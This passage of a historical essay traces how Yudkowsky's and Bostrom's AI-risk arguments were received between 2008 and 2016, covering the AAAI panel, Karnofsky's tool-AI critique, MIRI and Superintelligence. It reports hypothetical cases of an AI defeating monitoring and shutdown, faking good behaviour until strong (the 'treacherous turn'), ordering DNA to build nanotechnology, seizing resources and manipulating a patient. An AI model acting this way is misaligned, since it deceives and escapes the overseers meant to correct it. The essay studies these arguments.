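The warnings about testing matter most if an AI can go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful before anyone reacts. In 2001 Yudkowsky mostly assumed that it could. In 2008 he argued for this by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports ground in 1942. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

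The chain reaction in the reactor depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised *k* slowly, first by stacking layers of uranium and graphite and then by pulling out a control rod a few inches at a time. For hours the radiation rose a little after each pull and levelled off. Then *k* reached 1.0006, and the radiation began doubling every two minutes. A generation of neutrons took about a tenth of a second on average, so there were about 1,200 generations in two minutes, and 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is about two.

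Yudkowsky suggested that improvements to an AI might behave in the same way. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 others on average, the chain stops after about 1,667 improvements, or 1 / (1 − 0.9994). If each leads to 1.0006 others, the chain does not end on its own. A tiny change in the machine would therefore have an enormous effect, and years of slow progress would not help anyone predict what came next. He added that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and that evolutionary pressure on our ancestors had been fairly steady.

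The comparison shows that AI could improve suddenly even if research is slow, which was useful for readers who assumed otherwise. It can't show that AI would have a *k* above one. Uranium atoms are all alike, so the thousandth fission is as easy as the first, but an AI may use up the easy improvements early. Good's 1965 argument had left the same question open.

Yudkowsky then described what a very fast AI might do. A mind running a million times faster than ours would live through a year in 31 seconds. It could work out how proteins fold, email designs to a laboratory that makes DNA to order, and pay somebody to mix the vials when they arrived, or trick them into doing it. The proteins would form a crude machine that could build better ones, and the AI might have working nanotechnology within a week. It could harm people without hating them because, in the chapter's best-known line, "you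 are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

He admitted that this was only one path he had thought of, and that adding details makes a story more convincing but less probable. Scientists have since built AI systems that predict protein shapes and design new proteins, so the first step now looks much less fanciful, though the later steps are still speculation.

A designer who takes such a jump seriously can't rely on watching the AI, switching it off or controlling its rewards, because it might overcome all of these. Yudkowsky argued that the protection that matters is building an AI that doesn't want to harm people, and that the design has already failed once the AI starts looking for a way around the safeguards, even if they hold.

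### Who has to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people in a large body such as a legislature or the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place. He considered unanimous strategies unworkable, and majoritarian ones possible given decades and some luck. Local strategies seemed the most practical to him, because raising 100 million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics.

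Which of these strategies can work depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. If the first powerful AI can't do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can hold off a few bad ones, a majoritarian strategy makes sense. Researchers could copy each other's successes, and laws could require them to publish their safety plans. If a single AI can destroy humanity whatever the Friendly ones do, and no AI can stop people from building more, only unanimity would save us. He compared that case to dealing cards from a pack, where the ace of clubs is bound to turn up eventually.

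He planned for a third case, in which the first AI to cross some threshold determines the outcome. The threshold might be the ability to keep improving itself, or access to nanotechnology. An unFriendly AI that crossed it first could wipe out humanity, while a Friendly one could prevent any rival from doing so. A local strategy is therefore possible in principle, but somebody must get Friendly AI right at the first attempt, "before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard". He argued that preparing for this case was also safer, because an AI that stays Friendly through a sudden jump in intelligence should also stay Friendly through a gradual increase, but the reverse isn't true.

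That holds for the engineering, but less clearly for the politics. If several groups each decide that everything depends on being first, they have a reason to hurry, which makes a mistake more likely. Working on a local plan also takes time away from building the sort of majority that Yudkowsky said takes decades, so the campaigners would be starting late if the slow case turned out to be right.

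The scheme also clarifies Bostrom's idea of influencing the order in which technologies arrive. In Yudkowsky's terms, speeding up a useful technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, and giving one up for good usually requires unanimity. He agreed with Bostrom that AI should come before nanotechnology, provided it was Friendly AI. He added that nanotechnology would lead to vastly faster computers, and he had argued since 2001 that faster computers would advance AI more than they would advance Friendliness.

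He therefore didn't object in principle to limits on computing power. He thought AI researchers would fight restrictions on supercomputers "tooth and nail" and that the benefit was doubtful, but he wouldn't have bothered to oppose them. His main objection was that limits would be hard to enforce. Governments can watch for the large plants that enrich uranium, but the computer chips used for AI were already in people's watches and dishwashers, and only the knowledge of how to build it was missing. This objection looks less convincing now that companies train their strongest systems in enormous data centres, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium plant. It could become convincing again if the computing power needed for a dangerous system keeps falling.

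### An absent field

Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers in 2007 didn't see Friendly AI as part of their problem. He wrote that it was "absent from the conceptual landscape, not just unpopular or unfunded". Searching the literature, he found mostly short, non-technical papers with no common reference except Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He noted one important exception, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose 2003 edition mentioned the intelligence explosion and called for more research.

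He was most worried about the methods that were already improving. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had counted neural networks that can't inspect themselves among the easier cases. Now he objected that users have no idea how these networks reach their decisions, and that their developers hadn't been thinking about long-term safety. Programs produced by simulated evolution had a related fault, since they do what was asked under test conditions but may also do something else. In his "nightmare scenario", the field ends up with mature, powerful and publicly available techniques that can produce AI but not Friendly AI, and researchers would have to redo thirty years of work to develop techniques that could.

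## 2009 to 2013: how academics and funders received each account

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers didn't see Friendly AI as part of their problem. Over the next five years, opinions on the dangers of advanced AI came from a panel of AI researchers, a textbook, several philosophers and a charity evaluator. Some of the commentators had read Yudkowsky or Bostrom closely, and others showed no sign of having read either.

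These opinions are different kinds of evidence. A citation shows that a writer thought readers should know about a work, but people also cite work they disagree with. A chapter from a university press shows that an editor thought it was worth printing. Donors to the Singularity Institute may have believed its theory or just liked its annual conference.

One endorsement of Yudkowsky was cited with a misleading job title. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, defended the Singularity Institute by quoting Moshe Looks, "the lead AGI developer at Google", who had told an Oxford conference that AI developers really should listen to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also described Looks as Google's head of AGI research. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, quoted that description but later corrected it, writing that Google had no real AGI team and that Looks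 worked on a narrower problem, getting computers to infer programs from examples.

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is AI's main scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a desert race in 2005. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

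In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to draw attention to nearer-term problems, including privacy, malicious software that can learn, and who should pay when an autonomous system makes an expensive mistake.

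This is the strongest testimony from these years against both accounts, because the panelists knew how AI worked. But the interim report contains almost no argument. Horvitz and Selman mentioned scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable without explaining them. They came closest to an explanation when they remarked that AI researchers found progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to think superintelligence is far away, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be safe.

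The panel also seems to have had people other than Bostrom and Yudkowsky in mind. The interim report names Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected a largely happy Singularity, and refers to novels and films about rebellious robots. It names neither of them, and both had rejected the films' idea of a robot rebellion.

Despite their doubts, the panelists agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. These proposals were fairly close to the research Yudkowsky had asked for in 2008, though the panel didn't share his reasons for urgency.

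Selman later recalled in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Thrun's car had driven "blind" in 2005, and now programs were beginning to see and hear. The reasons Selman listed were technical and commercial developments, and he did not mention a new argument from Oxford or the Singularity Institute.

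The sceptical panel's co-chair recommended "Friendly AI by design", but credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He was using Yudkowsky's term without naming him, so counting citations to Yudkowsky would miss this case. The panel's report was short, but Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that long-term project to the panel's work in 2008 and 2009.

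### Three and a half pages in a textbook

Russell also co-wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig of Google. The third edition, published in December 2009, has about three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI. Russell and Norvig cited Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter for the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but should expect their own work to contain mistakes and the machine to change as it learns. They treated this as a problem of finding checks and balances that would keep an AI's goals friendly through those changes.

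Russell and Norvig had already mentioned the intelligence explosion in their 2003 edition, so Oxford's name can't explain their interest. The press probably did help by turning Yudkowsky's ideas into a chapter they could cite in a textbook without embarrassment. Muehlhauser pointed out that they had passed over machine ethics, an older, larger and more prestigious academic field. If they had chosen their sources by prestige alone, they would probably have done the reverse. The citation is therefore fairly good evidence that two experts found something useful in the argument. It doesn't show that they thought a catastrophe was likely, or that students reached the citation in a book of more than a thousand pages.

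The institute itself relied heavily on work from Oxford when it introduced newcomers to the subject. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) recommended six works for further reading, and *Creating Friendly AI* wasn't among them. Three were by Bostrom, and a fourth was Yudkowsky's chapter in the book Bostrom had edited.

### Chalmers and the intelligence explosion

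The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, had been interested in the intelligence explosion since he was a student. He returned to the subject when the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, invited him to speak. In 2010 he published a long article about it in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and that May he lectured on it at Oxford (Oxford Martin School, *Lecture*, 2010).

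Chalmers restated Good's 1965 argument in numbered steps. He used "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something prevents it, such as a war or a decision to stop.

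The step from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can improve so that it produces greater intelligence. Having children produces human intelligence, but parents can't easily refine the process to produce a superintelligence. Programming might be a method that people can refine in this way.

The last step depends on whether each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If intelligence could be measured on a simple scale and every machine could design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th successor would be more than ten times as intelligent as the first machine. But if each percentage gain were half as large as the one before, the total gain would never pass about 21%. Good had skipped this condition, but Chalmers stated it explicitly, which gave critics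 a specific claim to dispute.

The journal printed its commentaries over two issues. In his reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers expressed thanks for 26 contributions and said that some engaged with his article in detail while others developed their own ideas. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers hadn't shown that any existing method was extendible enough. The journal mistakenly printed a faulty draft of McDermott's paper. Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity*, offered some "reality checks" from neuroscience. Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, admired how clearly Chalmers wrote but thought the article might be a cunning intellectual trap, and compared its construction to Agatha Christie's.

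Good's argument had been in print for 45 years by then, so Chalmers's reputation must explain much of the attention. The editors had also invited contributions, so the number of commentaries is a poor measure of spontaneous interest. Chalmers had nonetheless improved the argument. His article made the intelligence explosion a more respectable topic for philosophers but gave less support to Yudkowsky's specific claims about how goal systems fail.

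### A joint chapter on ethics

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* together as a chapter for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter starts with a bank that uses a machine-learning program to judge mortgage applications. The bank hides applicants' race from the program, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. Nobody may be able to find out why if the program is a complicated neural network, but if it is a simple decision tree, an auditor may discover that it uses addresses in poor neighbourhoods as a substitute for race.

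They then explained why a more general AI would be harder to make safe. The designer of a toaster can think of the ways it might fail and guard against each one. Programmers can't plan a champion chess program's moves in advance, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2008. Engineers couldn't foresee everything a machine would do across many different settings, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do instead.

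Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared the resulting assurance to an aircraft engineer's promise that his plane is very safe, even though he has no idea how it will fly. They admitted the position was awkward, but didn't see what other guarantee would be possible for a general intelligence.

The chapter also covers duties towards machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of silicon or flesh and whether they were born or designed. Their proposal does not imply that a computer can be conscious.

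Handbook editors usually invite their authors, so the chapter is better evidence of the two men's standing than of how well their claims survived criticism. Cambridge was also a second major press, and Yudkowsky was now Bostrom's co-author rather than a contributor to his book. The mortgage example probably made the subject easier to accept, because readers can worry about an unaccountable bank without believing in superintelligence.

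### Hostile readers

Oxford's involvement did not persuade everyone. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The New Atlantis, a conservative American journal of technology and ethics, counts "endowed projects at major universities (including Oxford)" among the signs of a fringe movement that wanted to replace human nature. The essay concentrates on Yudkowsky. Its main objection is that nobody can guarantee that a machine will act morally without first settling what morality requires, which philosophers have failed to do in more than two thousand years.

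The essay illustrates this with a robot babysitter. A child asks for a bowl of ice cream, and Yudkowsky's rule of doing what people ask without causing them involuntary harm seems to permit it. But too much fat is unhealthy, too little may also be unhealthy for a child, and this child is very sad. In a harder case, an armed robot sees a man about to shoot someone and can stop him only by shooting first. Somebody suffers involuntary harm whatever the robot does, and better predictions wouldn't settle how it should weigh one life against the other.

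This is a good objection to any fixed list of prohibited harms. Yudkowsky had moved away from such lists by 2004, when he proposed that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more. The ice cream case is still a problem for that proposal, because well-informed parents may disagree. The essay is less fair when it suggests that Friendly AI theorists expected advanced machines to be harmless simply because they lacked human vices. Yudkowsky had argued that a machine without malice could still kill everyone to use their atoms.

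The science journalist John Horgan was more dismissive. In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, he called the Singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision. He mainly criticized Kurzweil and the hope of copying human minds into computers, which he thought unrealistic because neuroscientists understood so little about how brains encode information. Friendly AI didn't depend on copying a brain, so this objection didn't apply to it, though it is a serious one for mind uploading.

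### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

The most detailed outside assessment came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, a group that recommends charities to donors based on evidence of how much good they do. In June 2010 GiveWell published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

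In May 2012, Karnofsky gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He supposed that the institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched the machine on. The programmers might have made a mistake in writing down their values, or the values might have terrible consequences. The machine's picture of the world might also contain a flaw that appeared only after the machine had changed its surroundings. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where specialists still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice.

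In his reply that July, Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, but thought that not trying to build it would be worse, since somebody would then almost certainly build an unFriendly AI. This is a reasonable answer if there is no safer kind of AI to build, but Karnofsky thought there was.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and shows the driver the best one. If the driver doesn't like it, he can ask for another. The program has no goal that it could advance by deceiving him.

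Karnofsky distinguished between "agent" and "tool" programs. Both calculate which action would produce the most of some quantity, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to a person, who decides what to do. He thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in most or all modern software, so people should expect advanced AI to arrive as a tool. A superhuman tool could then help researchers design a safe agent, and might make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. He complained that the institute had never explained why it expected agents. Omohundro's paper on AI drives did not explain this either, because Omohundro had defined an AI as a system with goals.

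Yudkowsky answered in June that a superhuman planner would be nothing like Google Maps, which searches a known network of roads. A general planner would have to invent its own methods. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how much work this can take. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could improve on human plans in every field would need to do original research and write new programs.

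People would also have trouble checking the tool's advice. If it recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, biologists might be unable to confirm that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. The designers could require plans that people understand and accept, but then the tool would choose its words for their effect. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool convinces the patient that death is certain, and the patient chooses to die at once, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

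This example doesn't quite answer Karnofsky, whose tool was supposed to report its calculation in a fixed way, without trying to influence the listener. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that a plain report of a very complicated calculation might be unreadable, so something would have to decide what to leave out. He also denied that the institute had been negligent, arguing that many distinguished people had proposed obvious solutions to AI risk and hardly any had proposed a tool like Karnofsky's.

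Muehlhauser added that tools would eventually give way to agents because agents are more useful, and that even if six teams were careful, a seventh might build one. Later developments partly support both sides. The language models that became widely useful at first only produced text for people to read, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture. Companies then turned them into agents because customers wanted work done.

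### The unlikely scenario

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's plan assumed a sudden jump from existing specialised programs to a general superintelligence, with little time to learn in between. He thought it more likely that specialised tools would first change the world so much that theories from 2012 no longer applied. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet. He saw a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

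Applying his first figure to the remaining cases, in which the distinction does matter, puts the chance that the theory would be both relevant and successful below 1%. Karnofsky didn't do this multiplication, and he offered both figures as judgements rather than calculations.

Muehlhauser replied that the case for research didn't require a sudden jump. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people like, and that early research could improve the odds of a good outcome. This version is much easier to believe, but it gives less support to the institute's plan, because many kinds of research could improve the odds and a donor would still need a reason to fund this particular group.

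### Whether the institute was competent

Karnofsky doubted that the institute could carry out any plan. He had seen no impressive endorsements of its specific views. Its supporters mentioned Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, but after hearing the two men speak, Karnofsky thought both disagreed with it. He thought the staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational without having the achievements to show it, and that they spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, the Sequences. But he thought the essays didn't prove that Yudkowsky was rational, just as writing good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that someone could play it.

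Karnofsky also noted that the institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. Muehlhauser said that two former employees had taken the money and that the institute had won court judgments against them.

Muehlhauser largely accepted this part of the critique. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. He wrote that before September 2011 the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and very few peer-reviewed publications, and that most of the remedies were in *Nonprofit Kit For Dummies*. When he became director and called the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

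Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning, and noted that Yudkowsky did too. He considered the cause fairly promising, so he advised donors who cared about human extinction to set money aside for better organisations. He thus accepted much of Bostrom's case for attending to existential risk but rejected the charity that worked on Friendly AI.

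### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

By the time Karnofsky wrote, Muehlhauser was already trying to make the institute look and work more like a research organisation. He expected it to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. To save time, he gave much of the work to outside collaborators and planned to put in only 5% to 20% of the hours himself. He also hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain Yudkowsky's theory of decision-making for a leading philosophy journal, because there was no full account that most researchers would understand.

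Muehlhauser wasn't sure that academic papers were the best way to reach people. He thought the Sequences and Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel published free online, had done more to spread awareness of AI risk than a set of careful papers normally would. He saw the institute's independence as an advantage, since it could pursue ideas that universities found strange. FHI could offer credibility and a steady output of peer-reviewed work. Bostrom, too, thought it useful to have one organisation inside academia and one outside.

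In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute had published more than 30 papers and now had enough supporters to look for full-time researchers. It sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working under a narrow or "partisan" name. Its staff saw an advantage in the new name revealing less about the institute's purpose. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) announced a website that put research, not "movement-building", on the front page.

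Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had different reasons for the change. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records their October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky and two machine-learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic). Muehlhauser said that technical work drew much more interest from academics than work on strategy, which FHI and others were now doing. Yudkowsky had little hope of giving safety results to some unknown AI project thirty years later. He wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves, and thought safety had to be part of a system from the start.

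Steinhardt wasn't convinced that mathematicians had the right skills for this. Amodei asked whether a system became dangerous just because it used a neural network to see. Yudkowsky said he was fairly comfortable with learned perception at the level of power systems had then, but much more worried about learned methods that controlled how a system changed itself. He distrusted ordinary testing of such methods because a machine might succeed in ten thousand simulations and then meet real-world conditions that none of them had included.

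The institute was still small for what it hoped to do. Muehlhauser estimated that a proper Friendly AI team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, several times the institute's 2009 budget. Comparing that budget with FHI's wouldn't show which account was more credible, because the money came from different kinds of funders. The institute's donors mostly shared its concerns already. FHI had James Martin's gift to Oxford and European funding for work on human enhancement, neither of which was a judgement on Bostrom's view of AI. Citation totals wouldn't show which account was more credible either, since FHI's would include its papers on enhancement.

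### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky later recalled, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that he had treated the lack of endorsements as the most important fact about MIRI. He had reasoned that if the danger were real, there would be experts on it. Since they hadn't come forward, he thought they probably knew of a strong counterargument and weren't bothering to state it. He had guessed that the counterargument was the distinction between tools and agents.

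After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in the question, or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have an unstated rebuttal. In 2014 he skimmed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before publication and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though stated more clearly and carefully. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack the book, so its warm reception surprised him. He was also surprised to hear no AI researcher object along the lines of his tool argument.

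This is unusually good evidence about what made the danger credible, because Karnofsky knew both versions of the argument and had made a prediction about one of them. It suggests that the old arguments had failed to persuade people partly because of who was making them and how those people wrote. But Bostrom's clearer writing may have mattered as much as his Oxford post, and AI had improved by 2014. Karnofsky had also learned that reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools, and that it was hard to see how reinforcement learning and deep learning systems reached their answers.

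Karnofsky had been waiting for a verdict from experts, but in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) he concluded that no established field could claim to be the main source of expertise on these risks. By then he was directing grants at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder that had grown out of GiveWell, and had come to advocate spending money on AI risk. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI almost $15 million.

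## 2014 to 2016: Superintelligence and the first research agendas

In 2014, Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, the book whose warm reception surprised Karnofsky. In it, Bostrom combined the two accounts. In 2002 he had written four sentences about badly programmed superintelligence and referred readers to Yudkowsky. In the book he discussed at length how a machine's goals could go wrong and what designers might do about it, and he still presented such failures as a threat to humanity's survival.

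IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, ran a series of commentaries on the book that break its argument into three premises. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. It need not be benevolent, because more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (Bostrom calls this the "orthogonality thesis"). It would have a reason to gather resources whatever its goal, as Omohundro had argued in 2008. People are made of resources and need other resources to live, so they would be in its way.

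Bostrom argued that testing a machine might not show whether it could be trusted. A clever machine might behave well while it was weak, because its makers would otherwise change it, and stop behaving well once it was strong. He called this a "treacherous turn". He used his catalogue of failures to answer the suggestion that careful programmers could just give the machine a harmless goal.

### Three ways to fail

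Bostrom was interested in "malignant" failures, which are bad enough that nobody gets a second try. He described three kinds.

In a perverse instantiation, the machine achieves its goal in a way its makers would hate. If they tell it to make people smile, expecting it to use jokes, it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres.

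Bostrom's example combines the golem's misreading of a wish, from 2001, with the smiling faces that Yudkowsky used against Hibbard in 2008. Hibbard's machine might have classified a tiny picture as a happy person, an error that better training could perhaps have fixed. Bostrom's machine makes real people smile, exactly as its programmers asked. In Yudkowsky's 2008 terms that is a philosophical failure, so a more accurate smile detector wouldn't help.

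Like Yudkowsky in 2008, Bostrom thought that a machine could understand what people meant without caring about it. He added that it could use this understanding to pretend to care until it was too strong to correct. The commentary mentions Richard Loosemore's objection that this argument assumes a style of AI that nobody has to build, a weakness the 2001 catalogue shared.

Infrastructure profusion happens when a machine turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for a modest goal. Bostrom's examples include paperclips and the Riemann story, which Russell and Norvig's textbook credits to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He also included wireheading, because a machine might use every available resource to keep its reward signal at the maximum. This puts a subgoal stomp and wireheading under one heading. The grouping works for describing the danger, because the damage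 is the same, but it is less useful to a designer, who would need a different repair for each.

He also considered a repair that the earlier catalogues had hardly discussed, asking the machine for enough instead of as much as possible. Suppose its goal is to make between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the value of any plan is its probability of success. A sensible machine would never be quite certain that it had counted correctly. Even at 99.9999%, building a bigger computer to check the count might raise the probability slightly, and the goal gives the machine no reason not to build one. The designers could tell it to settle for a 95% chance of success, but many enormous projects would also offer that chance, and nothing in the goal makes the machine choose a small one.

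The argument works only if the machine puts no value on what it uses up. A designer could add a penalty for disturbing the world, but would then have to define "disturbing", a problem researchers soon took up under the name "side effects". The IEET commentary was undecided about the reasoning and left open whether such outlandish possibilities become likely once a machine is advanced enough.

Mind crime is harm that a machine does inside its own computations. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence running a simulation so detailed that the simulated people are conscious, and then torturing or deleting them. Neither Yudkowsky's five failures of 2001 nor his two broad kinds of 2008 include anything like this. It fits Bostrom's interest in simulations and the argument in his joint chapter with Yudkowsky that a mind made of silicon could matter as much as one made of flesh. It is unusual on the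 list because it might harm no one outside the computer.

### What the book owes to Yudkowsky

Bostrom credited Yudkowsky with two substantial ideas. One is the 2008 story of an AI that orders DNA by mail and builds nanotechnology, which Bostrom retold in a boxed passage. The other is coherent extrapolated volition, the 2004 proposal that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more. Bostrom discussed it at length as a way to choose a superintelligence's goal.

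The IEET commentary adds a third parallel, Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky compared a goal system to a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits of his number correctly doesn't reach somebody who is 90% similar to him. He also imagined aliens who share almost all our values but are much harder to bore, so they spend the future replaying one perfect experience. The telephone comparison holds only if any error in a goal is as serious as a wrong digit. Some errors might do little harm, and Bostrom himself thought that many failures would be benign.

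Bostrom had published the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, and he named the three failures. Crediting each of the other ideas to Bostrom or Yudkowsky would be partly arbitrary, because they had been reading each other's work for well over a decade. Readers who had never heard of the Singularity Institute could now read much of Yudkowsky's account in a book by an Oxford professor.

### The open letter

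According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and won endorsements from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Neither was an AI researcher, so their endorsements were weak evidence that the argument was right, but Musk could fund research.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference on the future of AI. It led to an open letter, signed by more than 8,000 people, that endorsed a list of research topics. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes these topics in detail. Daniel Dewey held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at FHI. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, commented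 on a draft of the paper, as did Hibbard, Muehlhauser and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

Much of the document concerns near-term problems, such as lost jobs, driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. A person could sign the letter without believing in superintelligence, so the 8,000 signatures are weak evidence of concern about extinction. They do show that researchers could now work on AI and also express worry about it in public.

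Russell and colleagues divided the technical work into four parts. Verification covers the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity covers "Did I build the right system?" Security means keeping intruders out, and control means being able to fix a system after building it wrong. The first two questions closely match Yudkowsky's technical and philosophical failures, but software engineers had been asking them since at least the 1980s, so the match doesn't show that anyone borrowed from him.

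"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrated validity with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If the robot's goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can repeatedly dump its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt, so the designer should have asked for a clean floor instead.

Their case for long-term research is much shorter than Bostrom's. Researchers disagree about whether AI will surpass people at most mental tasks, but few would confidently call the chance negligible. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, and a modest research budget can be justified in the same way, without a figure like Bostrom's 25%. The comparison is imperfect because insurance pays after a fire, while nobody could promise that research would prevent a catastrophe or make up for one.

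### The grants

On 15 January, days after the conference, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) announced that Musk, one of its advisers, had given $10 million for a grants programme that FLI would run. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy.

FLI planned to spend about $6 million in the first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that the round funded 37 research teams with about $7 million.

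| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, with Cambridge | $1,500,000 | A research centre on AI strategy and policy |
| MIRI | $250,000 | Research on aligning superintelligence |
| AI Impacts | $49,310 | A year of forecasting research |

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists Bostrom's award as the only one for a centre. It was about a fifth of the total and six times MIRI's. The difference is partly because a centre costs more than a project, so it isn't a fair measure of how the judges rated the two accounts. Some of the field was still small. AI Impacts, for example, could now afford a part-time researcher until September 2016.

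A larger grant followed in December. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced a new centre at Cambridge, paid for by the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley were partners, and FHI took part.

### MIRI's agenda

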